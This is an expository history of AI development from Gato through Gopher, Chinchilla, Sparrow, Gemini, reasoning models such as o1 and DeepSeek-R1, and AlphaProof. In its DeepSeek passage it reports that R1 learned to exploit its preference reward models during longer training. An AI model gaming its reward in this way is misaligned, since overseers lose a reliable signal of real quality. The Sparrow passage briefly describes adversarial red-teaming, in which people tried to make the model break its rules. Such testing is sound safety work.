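In an Atari game, the sequence is a screen, a button press, the next screen, the next button press and so on. Gato predicts the next button, and the software presses it and adds the resulting screen to the sequence. Gato is trained like a language model, except that it learns to predict only text and actions, not images. Because different tasks can look alike, Gato usually gets part of a successful demonstration as a prompt to show which task it should do.

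Of the 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, which supplied 85% of the training data. Gato itself learned them by imitation, not reinforcement learning. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, it reached at least half of the expert's score, on a scale where random play counts as zero. That is a remarkable range for one network, but half of an expert's score is a low standard for many uses. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

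Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached that level on 44, so training on other tasks as well had made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues thought a larger model might close the gap, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

### Why Gato still needed specialists

Gato learned mostly by imitating specialist agents. For each simulated environment, DeepMind recorded reinforcement learning agents that performed at or near the best level available, and it generally kept only games in which they reached at least 80% of their top sustained performance. Gato could replace hundreds of these networks, but they had to be trained first, and adding a new simulated task in this way would require training another agent to do it.

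GPT-3 didn't have this problem because people had already written its training text. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that no comparable dataset existed for control tasks, and suggested learning from online videos. They also pointed out that specialist agents, once trained, can produce as much high-quality data as a lab wants.

Later work suggests that specialists can be a useful stage in building a generalist. *SEAgent* (2025) describes training an agent to operate several computer programs. Training one agent on all of them directly worked worse than training a specialist for each. But a single model trained to imitate the specialists, and then given further reinforcement learning, did better than the specialists combined. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) instead used Gato's design to predict the results of actions so that a planner could choose between them.

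### How much Gato transferred

To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each:

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Training on everything helped most; text and images alone did not help |
| Assembling an object with a simulated arm | Training on everything helped most, by a smaller margin; text and images alone made it worse |
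| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Other tasks in the same world were enough; text and images also helped |
| *Boxing* on Atari | No benefit; starting from random weights seemed to work better |

Transfer therefore depended heavily on how similar the tasks were. The best result came from block stacking with a real robot. Gato had already been trained to stack red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated examples, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts.

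Gato also lacked GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt. It could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, which sometimes covered just a few moments of play. In early tests, demonstrations of unfamiliar environments did little to improve its performance. Learning a new task still required fine-tuning, which produced another set of weights. DeepMind later built its game-playing agent SIMA 2 on Gemini, which already had broad knowledge from pretraining.

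## 2020–2023: DeepMind's late turn to language and the merger that produced Gemini

DeepMind was training large language models while other researchers at the lab were building XLand and Gato. It had collected a huge amount of training text by November 2020, six months after the GPT-3 paper, and had a working chatbot by September 2022. But language was one research topic among many, and DeepMind didn't release any of these models to the public. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the combined lab announced Gemini in December 2023.

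### Why Hassabis doubted language models

Hassabis explained his early doubts to Mallaby after ChatGPT came out, and UX Magazine published an excerpt from the resulting biography. He used to think that a machine that had read all of Wikipedia would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes, or what it feels like to pick one up.

AI researchers use the term *grounding problem* for the difficulty of connecting words to the things they refer to. In the 1990s, an AI system might have had the sentence "A dog has legs" in its database, but it couldn't connect the word "legs" to the right part of a picture of a dog. Hassabis believed that a machine could learn such connections only by acting, which is why DeepMind had started with games.

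He also thought human life was too varied for text to capture. Five or ten years earlier, he would have guessed that describing everything people might do would take something like 10^50 bits.

Hassabis now thinks he was wrong on both points. He says language is "more inherently grounded than we thought", because the people who give language models feedback have experienced the world themselves. On variety, he points to the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet, which turned out to cover most of what people do. He had expected a model trained on them to be far from understanding civilization, but he calls the results "unreasonably effective".

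His explanation of grounding is probably incomplete. GPT-3 was trained without feedback from human testers, yet it picked the sensible ending to a short story 83% of the time without being shown examples. Most of its grounding must have come from the training text, whose writers had also dropped glasses and seen dogs. His numbers are only illustrative, since a word count doesn't measure experience, but text clearly covers much more of life than he expected.

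Hassabis gave this account to a biographer after a rival had succeeded with the approach he doubted. But there is earlier evidence for it in DeepMind's original business plan, which criticised "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses", including the idea "that language is intelligence expressed".

Taste, as well as theory, seems to have contributed to DeepMind's late turn to language. In February 2023 Hassabis told a Swiss newspaper that his "research soul was a bit disappointed" by how inelegant the solution was, since it was just "the brute force of more computing power and data" (Fulterer, 2023, translated as *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). He added that this approach gave the best results, so DeepMind was building on it too.

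DeepMind's other work was also going well, which made it easier to leave language to others. Hassabis told TIME later in 2023 that he still considered AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting protein shapes, more consequential for science than chatbots.

### Gopher

DeepMind worked on language despite Hassabis's doubts, and he co-wrote the paper on its first very large language model. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described Gopher, a transformer with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, from web pages, books, news and code.

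Gopher beat the best published language models on 100 of the 124 tasks where a comparison was possible. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. On a reading test for high-school students, it scored 71.6%, while a model with almost twice as many parameters scored 47.9%.

Rae and colleagues also trained smaller models on the same text. Gopher's advantage over them was largest in subjects such as medicine and the humanities. The advantage was much smaller in mathematics and logic, where Gopher did worse than a smaller model on some tests. The researchers thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of reasoning.

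When asked "What am I thinking?", Gopher produced text like a personal blog instead of a reply. The team turned it into a chatbot by adding a prompt that described a polite assistant and showed the start of a conversation. In 1,400 ratings, a version fine-tuned on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue did no better than the prompted one, which surprised the team. The prompted version could discuss cell biology fairly well, but it gave the value of e^(iπ) + 1 as 2 instead of 0, and answered no when asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers so far.

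DeepMind (2021) presented its work on language models as part of "a broader portfolio of AI research". Rae and colleagues also called safety "a central motivation". Like OpenAI's safety researchers in 2019, they argued that people need language to convey what they want, and added that machines need it to explain what they are doing. Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, had helped to propose debate as a way of supervising AI, so the safety motive was real. But DeepMind had aimed to build AGI since its founding in 2010, which was reason enough to study GPT-3's success, and the paper doesn't show which motive mattered more to the lab.

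### Chinchilla: how to spend a compute budget

DeepMind's most influential work on language was about how large a model should be for a given amount of training compute. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute has to train a larger model on fewer tokens.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, DeepMind's researchers trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the resulting loss with this formula:

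L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that the team fitted to its results. When a lab makes a model bigger without increasing its budget, the second term shrinks but the third grows. The best size is the one that gives the lowest total.

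The researchers also estimated the best size in two other ways. In one, they chose nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. All three methods gave similar answers, implying that a lab with 100 times as much compute should use 8 to 10 times as many parameters and 10 to 12 times as many tokens. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gives about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as many tokens.

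Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short training runs. Training usually adjusts the weights a lot at first and much less towards the end, which helps lower the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same number of tokens and, for short runs, used losses from partway through, when the adjustments were still large. This made models trained on less data look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, and DeepMind's team thought it had contributed to the recommendation to increase model size faster than data. Kaplan and colleagues had also used mostly smaller models.

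DeepMind estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters on 205 billion. That is about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing D with 20N in the formula for compute gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Training Gopher took 5.76 × 10^23 calculations, so the best N for the same budget is the square root of 5.76 × 10^23 / 120. This comes to about 69 billion parameters, with 1.4 trillion tokens. To test the prediction, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

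| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. Professional forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It needed about a quarter as much compute as Gopher to produce each token, which matters a lot for a model with many users.

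By the same rule, OpenAI could have made better use of GPT-3's compute by training a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The rule also made data look scarce. DeepMind estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, but Hassabis put the whole internet at 14 trillion words, or about 19 trillion tokens.

The evidence at full scale came from only two models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data may have included more of the test material. The rule minimises only the training loss for a given amount of training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because the extra training produces a model that is cheap to run.

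DeepMind knew that publishing the rule would help its competitors. Hassabis told TIME in January 2023 that an internal ethics board had discussed whether publication would let less scrupulous companies build more powerful models. DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". He also suggested that the field might soon have to stop publishing openly.

### Sparrow, the chatbot DeepMind kept back

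In September 2022, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot it had made from Chinchilla using RLHF. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the 23 rules DeepMind gave Sparrow, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice.

In one task, people read a conversation and picked the best of several possible replies. In a second task, they received one of the rules and tried to get Sparrow to break it. The team used this data to train reward models that predicted how much people would like a reply and whether it broke a rule, then used those models to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning.

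Sparrow could also search the web. Each conversation was a script with parts for a user, an agent, a search query and a search result. If the model gave "search query" a higher probability than "agent" as the next part, it wrote a query. Software sent the query to Google and added the result to the script. Sparrow then replied, with the evidence shown beside its answer.

On factual questions, the evidence supported Sparrow's answer 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters preferred its replies to those of a version of Chinchilla that was only prompted. But Glaese and colleagues found that their training could make some biases worse, and wrote that the rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

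DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept". Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind hadn't deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types", and that it was "not close" to business use.

The plan changed after ChatGPT. In January 2023, Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow that year. He said it was taking time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Sparrow could already do this in September, so presumably DeepMind wanted it to work more reliably. Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) still mentioned a planned release in March. Later that year, Hassabis told TIME, "We didn't release Sparrow in the end as a stand-alone model", but said DeepMind had used what it learned. He said the lab had since reduced the rate of rule-breaking from 10% to 1%.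 The difficulty was doing this without making the model less creative or less willing to answer.

Sparrow's flaws only partly explain why DeepMind did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though it also stated false things confidently and reproduced biases from its training data. The two companies had comparable technology in late 2022 but different standards for release.

### Who paid for DeepMind

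DeepMind could afford to keep Sparrow as a research project because it didn't depend on selling anything to the public. Reports on its UK accounts give these figures, in millions of pounds:

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54.4 | −302.2 |
| 2018 | 102.8 | −470.2 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | −476.6 |
| 2020 | 826 | +43.8 |

DeepMind lost about £1.25 billion from 2017 to 2019. Salaries were a large part of the cost. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* puts staff costs at £398 million in 2018, nearly twice the 2017 figure. DeepMind also had £1.04 billion of debt due in 2019. That year, Google wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind, probably covering the same debt, according to Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*. DeepMind's parent also promised to keep funding it for at least another year.

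DeepMind made its first profit in 2020 because Alphabet paid it more. DeepMind sold only to Google companies, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) quotes the filing, which attributes DeepMind's revenue to a research and development agreement with another company in the group. Revenue more than tripled in 2020, while expenses rose only from £717 million to £780 million. If revenue had stayed at its 2019 level, DeepMind would have lost more than £500 million.

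An anonymous source told CNBC that the amount Alphabet paid for internal services "can be entirely arbitrary", according to Becker's Hospital Review. DeepMind's accounts are consistent with that claim. They are good evidence of what DeepMind spent, but not of what its work was worth to Google.

Unlike OpenAI, which needed investors and customers, DeepMind had to satisfy only Alphabet. This protected its long-term research while Alphabet was willing to wait, but it left the lab little room to refuse when Google needed a competitor to ChatGPT. In 2021, Alphabet had also ended talks about giving DeepMind an independent legal structure.

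### What ChatGPT changed at Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, ten weeks after DeepMind presented Sparrow. Anyone could try ChatGPT for free, and it quickly became hugely popular. Hassabis told Fulterer that the public's reaction surprised him more than the system did, because Google and DeepMind already had similar systems they hadn't released.

The reaction mattered to Google because people who get answers from a chatbot need a search engine less. In the introduction to the February 2023 interview, Fulterer wrote that Google was worried about its position and that Hassabis and his staff now had to release a competitor. Hassabis wouldn't give a release date and said they were still deciding what the product had to do.

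He was much blunter with Mallaby. "This is wartime," he said, as quoted in the Substack *Book review* of the biography, adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked their tanks on the lawn". A few months earlier, he had urged AI companies not to move fast and break things. He described the change at DeepMind as a difficult move "from science to engineering, from research to products".

### The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain

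In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would bring the company's AI talent into one team backed by Google's computing resources.

Until then, Google had funded separate series of language models. DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla, while researchers elsewhere at Google had built the dialogue model LaMDA and the PaLM series. Each large model needed thousands of chips and many specialised engineers, so competing inside one company was expensive. Hassabis later told TIME that the merger let them move faster and that large models required "coordinated big engineering". He also pointed to Google's reach through six products with more than 2 billion users each. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) also gives faster progress as the reason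 for combining the teams.

Journalists put more weight on competition. TIME reported that ChatGPT had caught Google "flat-footed" and that the company merged its labs in response. Competition better explains the timing, because Google had run the two labs separately for nine years and could have pooled their resources at any point. The cost of training large models helps explain why Google merged the labs rather than telling each to build its own answer to ChatGPT.

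The merger also raised questions about how much independence DeepMind still had. When TIME suggested that Google was tightening its control, Hassabis said it was "very much the opposite", because Google's AI principles had drawn heavily on DeepMind's. But shared principles are a much weaker safeguard than the separate legal structure DeepMind had sought, since the parent company still makes the final decisions. By 2024, other Alphabet companies employed all of DeepMind's workforce, according to a DeepMind statement.

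### Gemini: one model for text, images, sound and video

The merged lab announced Gemini in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes a family of *multimodal* transformers, which handle several kinds of data. They were trained on text, images, audio and video together from the start, whereas earlier systems, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, added images to a model already trained on language.

Like Gato, Gemini takes in a single sequence that can mix different kinds of data. Video enters as a series of still frames, and sound as features from a speech-processing model. Gemini can produce images as well as text, by generating tokens that stand for parts of a picture. It learned mainly from existing material, such as web pages, books, code, pictures and recordings, so unlike Gato it didn't need specialist agents to produce its training data.

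In one example, a teacher has drawn a skier on a slope, and a student has handwritten a solution for the skier's speed at the bottom. Gemini reads the handwriting, finds the step where the student went wrong, and gives the correct speed as √(2 × 9.81 × 40), or about 28 metres per second. The task requires interpreting the drawing and the handwriting as well as solving the physics problem.

Gemini 1.0 came in three main sizes:

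- *Ultra* was the largest and most capable.
- *Pro* was cheaper and faster to run.
- *Nano* was small enough for a phone, in versions with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. It learned partly by imitating the larger models.

Google used Chinchilla's rule to decide how much data the largest models needed, and trained the smaller ones on much more than the rule recommended. It didn't publish the parameter counts or the number of training tokens for Ultra or Pro, although DeepMind had published both for Gopher and Chinchilla. Hassabis's warning about the end of open publishing had therefore already partly come true.

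Training Ultra took chips in several data centres at once. At this scale, the team expected faulty hardware to silently corrupt the calculations every week or two, so it had to build ways to find the faults and replay the affected steps. Hassabis had given this kind of engineering as a reason for the merger.

### The dispute over Gemini's results

Google reported that Ultra had set records on 30 of 32 tests. Google's main claim was that Ultra was the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, scoring 90.0% to the experts' 89.8%. The previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had scored 86.4%.

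The comparison with GPT-4 was unfair because the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 had seen five example questions and then answered directly. Ultra wrote out its reasoning and answered each question 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, the software used the most common one, and otherwise it used the answer Ultra gave without reasoning. The Gemini paper includes the scores for both models under each method:

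| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 attempts with written reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Five examples, then a direct answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Gemini Ultra scored higher than GPT-4 when given a lot of extra computing on each question, but GPT-4 scored higher in the ordinary test. Google published all four scores, but its headline compared Ultra's best score with GPT-4's weaker one.

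Many of Ultra's other leads over GPT-4 were small. It scored 53.2% against 52.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 74.9% against 73.9% on a new programming test. Differences in training data could easily have a larger effect. Ultra initially scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After only a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test, and with a different prompt, it scored 96.0%.

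Google also drew criticism for a video in which Gemini seemed to hold a spoken conversation about a live video feed. The company soon confirmed that its staff had prompted the model with still images from the footage and typed text.

The strongest claim in *Gemini*, for a lab moving away from specialists, was that training on everything together had matched or beaten systems built for one kind of data. The image tests support this only in part. On these three, the best earlier system was one that Google had fine-tuned for the particular test:

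| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 with images | Fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs | 82.3% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| Understanding science diagrams | 79.5% | 78.2% | 81.4% |
| Answering questions about photographs | 77.8% | 77.2% | 86.1% |

Ultra beat GPT-4 on all three and the specialist on one. Google claimed records for Ultra on all nine of its image tests, which is true only if the better fine-tuned systems are excluded. It acknowledged that comparing those systems with a model that had no task-specific training wasn't like for like. Ultra's results were impressive for a model doing all these tasks with the same weights, but a developer who cared only about questions on photographs would still have done better with the specialist.

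Google DeepMind continued to make specialized systems, now based on Gemini. For AlphaCode 2, it fine-tuned Gemini Pro on competitive programming problems and used it to generate a huge number of possible programs. Software then filtered and grouped them, and another fine-tuned copy of Gemini Pro picked the most promising. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and outperformed an estimated 85% of human entrants.

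## 2024–2026: General models take over work done by specialists

AlphaCode 2 relied on a selection procedure that engineers had designed for programming contests. Over the next two years, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that they could drop much of this task-specific engineering if they trained the language model with enough reinforcement learning.

OpenAI showed this first with o1, a model that writes out long step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time, solved 12%. o1's score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each question.

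### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI published few details of its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek fully described a similar one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek began with a language model of 671 billion parameters, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic.

The model writes 16 responses to each question, and software checks the final answers by comparing them with the known solution or by running the program on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the reasoning is any good. Each response then gets an advantage:

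A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and it limits each adjustment in a similar way to PPO. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, but this method uses the mean reward of the 16 responses instead.

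If all 16 responses are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. DQN got stuck in *Montezuma's Revenge* in the same way. Pretraining makes this much less common. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's model could solve 15.6% of AIME problems. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed.

After 10,400 training steps, the model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of AIME problems. Its responses had become much longer, and it had started to check its work and go back when an approach failed, without being shown how. At one stage it suddenly began writing "wait" far more often.

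DeepSeek presented this as reasoning learned without human demonstrations. The reinforcement learning used none, but the pretraining text included a lot of worked mathematics and code, as well as some answers that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted online. To test whether copying explained the result, DeepSeek repeated the training on a small mathematics model released before o1. It scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version with ordinary fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning did contribute. But when DeepSeek tried small models without that focus on mathematics, they didn't improve, and their longer responses became repetitive.

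The extra writing helps because later steps can build on earlier ones. On 366 competition problems, the finished R1 model averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Running GPT-4o 64 times per problem and taking the most common answer raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because each attempt starts over without building on the others.

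### What this shares with AlphaZero

AlphaZero and R1-Zero learned by trial and error, with software judging the results. DeepMind's and OpenAI's reasoning models also perform better with more computation before each decision, as the Go programs did.

Researchers at OpenAI had this comparison in mind. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Noam Brown (2026) starts with the poker programs he built before joining the company and with AlphaGo Zero's search, then asks whether language models have a general way to use more computation. He says o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's 2025 mathematics model for hours. By 2026, systems built around such models worked for days or weeks.

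Reasoning models search very differently from AlphaZero, though. AlphaZero's tree search is a separate program, while a reasoning model only writes one token after another. The model can try an idea, reject it and return to an earlier one, which *o1 a technical primer* calls implicit search, but no outside program keeps track of the branches.

DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's kind of search and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reviews that decision, gives two reasons. There are far more possible texts than chess positions, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, which tended to trap the model in mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value network to judge half-finished reasoning, so the search couldn't produce better examples for the model to learn from. DeepSeek said that its failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

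AlphaZero also started from random weights and got an endless supply of new positions from self-play, whereas a reasoning model starts with human writing, and people have to find it questions with checkable answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this kind of training as an improvement on RLHF because it removes the need for human feedback, but it does so only for questions whose answers can be checked. To make R1 good at writing and conversation, DeepSeek returned to reward models trained on preferences. It used them for only the last 400 steps because the model learned to exploit them with longer training.

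### Mathematics: AlphaProof, then Gemini

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives high-school students six problems, each worth 7 points, over two 4.5-hour sessions. Google DeepMind used two specialist systems on the 2024 problems and a version of Gemini on the 2025 problems.

AlphaProof, the main system in 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it works in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The equivalent of a board position is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that might simplify an expression or split the problem into cases. The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. A network with 3 billion parameters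 suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses its output much as AlphaZero's did. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so the search favors the part that looks hardest.

AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems to train on, because self-play could not generate them from a starting position as it can in a board game, and few problems existed in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini to translate about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, and the main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 more.

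For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes through more training. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variations on the problem, some of them easier, and AlphaProof practices on these until it can solve the original. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, this raised the share it solved from 33.2% with two TPU-minutes per problem to 58.3% with 500 TPU-days per problem, which is 360,000 times as much computing.

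At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of possible answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three problems, including one that only five contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by rule, solved a fourth. Together, the systems scored one point short of gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

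A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Gemini had worked directly from the official problems and written its proofs in ordinary language. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think |
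| Problems as given | Experts' translations into formal language | Official text |
| Time | 19 seconds for geometry, 2–3 days for each of the others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Level | Top of the silver range | Low end of the gold range |
| Who scored the proofs | Two leading mathematicians | Olympiad coordinators |

OpenAI announced its result two days before Google did. Its model also scored 35 and solved the same five problems, according to Willison's weblog note *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

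The seven-point difference is weak evidence that Gemini was better at mathematics, because it amounts to one problem and the two years had different problems. It matters more that Gemini finished in hours, needed no experts to translate the problems, and worked in ordinary language, so the same method can also be used on questions that nobody knows how to write in Lean.

But Google had given this version of Gemini more preparation than the one customers were using: further reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints on how to approach the Olympiad. The coordinators confirmed that its solutions were correct but did not examine the system. Google also didn't say how much computing it used, and running many lines of reasoning in parallel could make a few hours very expensive. So the 2025 result shows that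 a general model can beat specialist systems after some specialist preparation, but it doesn't show that such preparation no longer matters.

AlphaProof was only partly a specialist system, since it depended on Gemini for translations, candidate answers and practice problems. Hassabis says that Deep Think's approach was in turn "inspired by AlphaGo". The published description supports this only loosely, since it includes reinforcement learning and the exploration of several solutions but no tree search.

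The two methods also overlapped in time. Google had already tried a natural-language system based on Gemini on the 2024 problems and called the results promising. The AlphaProof paper, published in *Nature* in November 2025, still described the Olympiad as "out of reach for current LLMs", four months after Gemini's gold-level score. That description was presumably written before July, and it shows how fast the general models were catching up.

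AlphaProof keeps one clear advantage because Lean guarantees its proofs are correct. Someone has to check Gemini's proofs by reading them, which is manageable for six Olympiad problems but harder for a long proof of something new. Luong and Lockhart said Google was continuing with both methods and expected future systems to combine them.

### Programming: o1-ioi, then o3

OpenAI ran a similar comparison in programming, with better information about what changed. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives contestants ten hours to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions for each. Every problem is divided into *subtasks*, each worth part of the marks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI prepared for the 2024 contest.

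OpenAI first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers then built a procedure around it:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run all the programs on them, and group programs that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failing tests. The engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
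4. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks, and move on once a subtask is solved.

o1-ioi took part under the contestants' conditions and scored 213 of 600 points, slightly below the middle of the field. Gold needed about 360. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the procedure was worth almost 60 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362 without any selection at all. It could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure often failed to pick them out.

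OpenAI then tested o3, its next general reasoning model, on the same problems. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, without splitting it into subtasks. OpenAI submitted 50 of them, the normal limit, choosing those on which the model had done the most computation. o3 scored 396 points, above the gold threshold.

o3 had learned to do some of the selection itself. On problems where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the outputs of the two on small examples. Nobody had programmed this check for the contest.

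Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, show how much each change added:

| System | Rating | Share of human competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi without selection | 1,807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8% |

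Contest-specific work raised o1's rating by a total of 541 points. The extra training contributed only 134 of those, and a very simple filter contributed 285. Moving to o3 then added another 510 points.

OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. The results support that for this contest, but they don't show that general training is a better use of the same resources. OpenAI says o3 used much more training compute than o1, without giving amounts. It never tested o3 with o1-ioi's selection procedure or gave o1-ioi an equal amount of training, so the extra training could explain much or all of the gap. OpenAI also tested o3 after the contest, using a version with newer training data, though it says the data ended before the contest and that it searched for leaked problems.

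Hand-built search can still make up for a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a procedure much like o1-ioi's. They generated many programs, grouped them by behavior, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. With this procedure, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, reached gold level at the 2025 contest.

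o3's extra training was also useful outside contests, which for a company is the better argument for it. On a set of 500 real software problems, o3 solved 22.8 percentage points more than o1, without any procedure designed for contests. The engineering behind o1-ioi's handling of subtasks and submission order would not have helped with those problems.

### AlphaEvolve: a general model inside a search

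Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines a general model, Gemini, with a search run by separate software. It starts with a working program and a way to score it, such as measuring how fast it runs. Gemini suggests changes to the code, and the software runs and scores each new version. The system keeps promising versions as starting points for further changes and discards those that score badly.

The search is hand-built, but the model inside it doesn't need retraining for each problem, because Gemini can already write programs. A user who wants to improve a different algorithm supplies a new program and a new scoring function.

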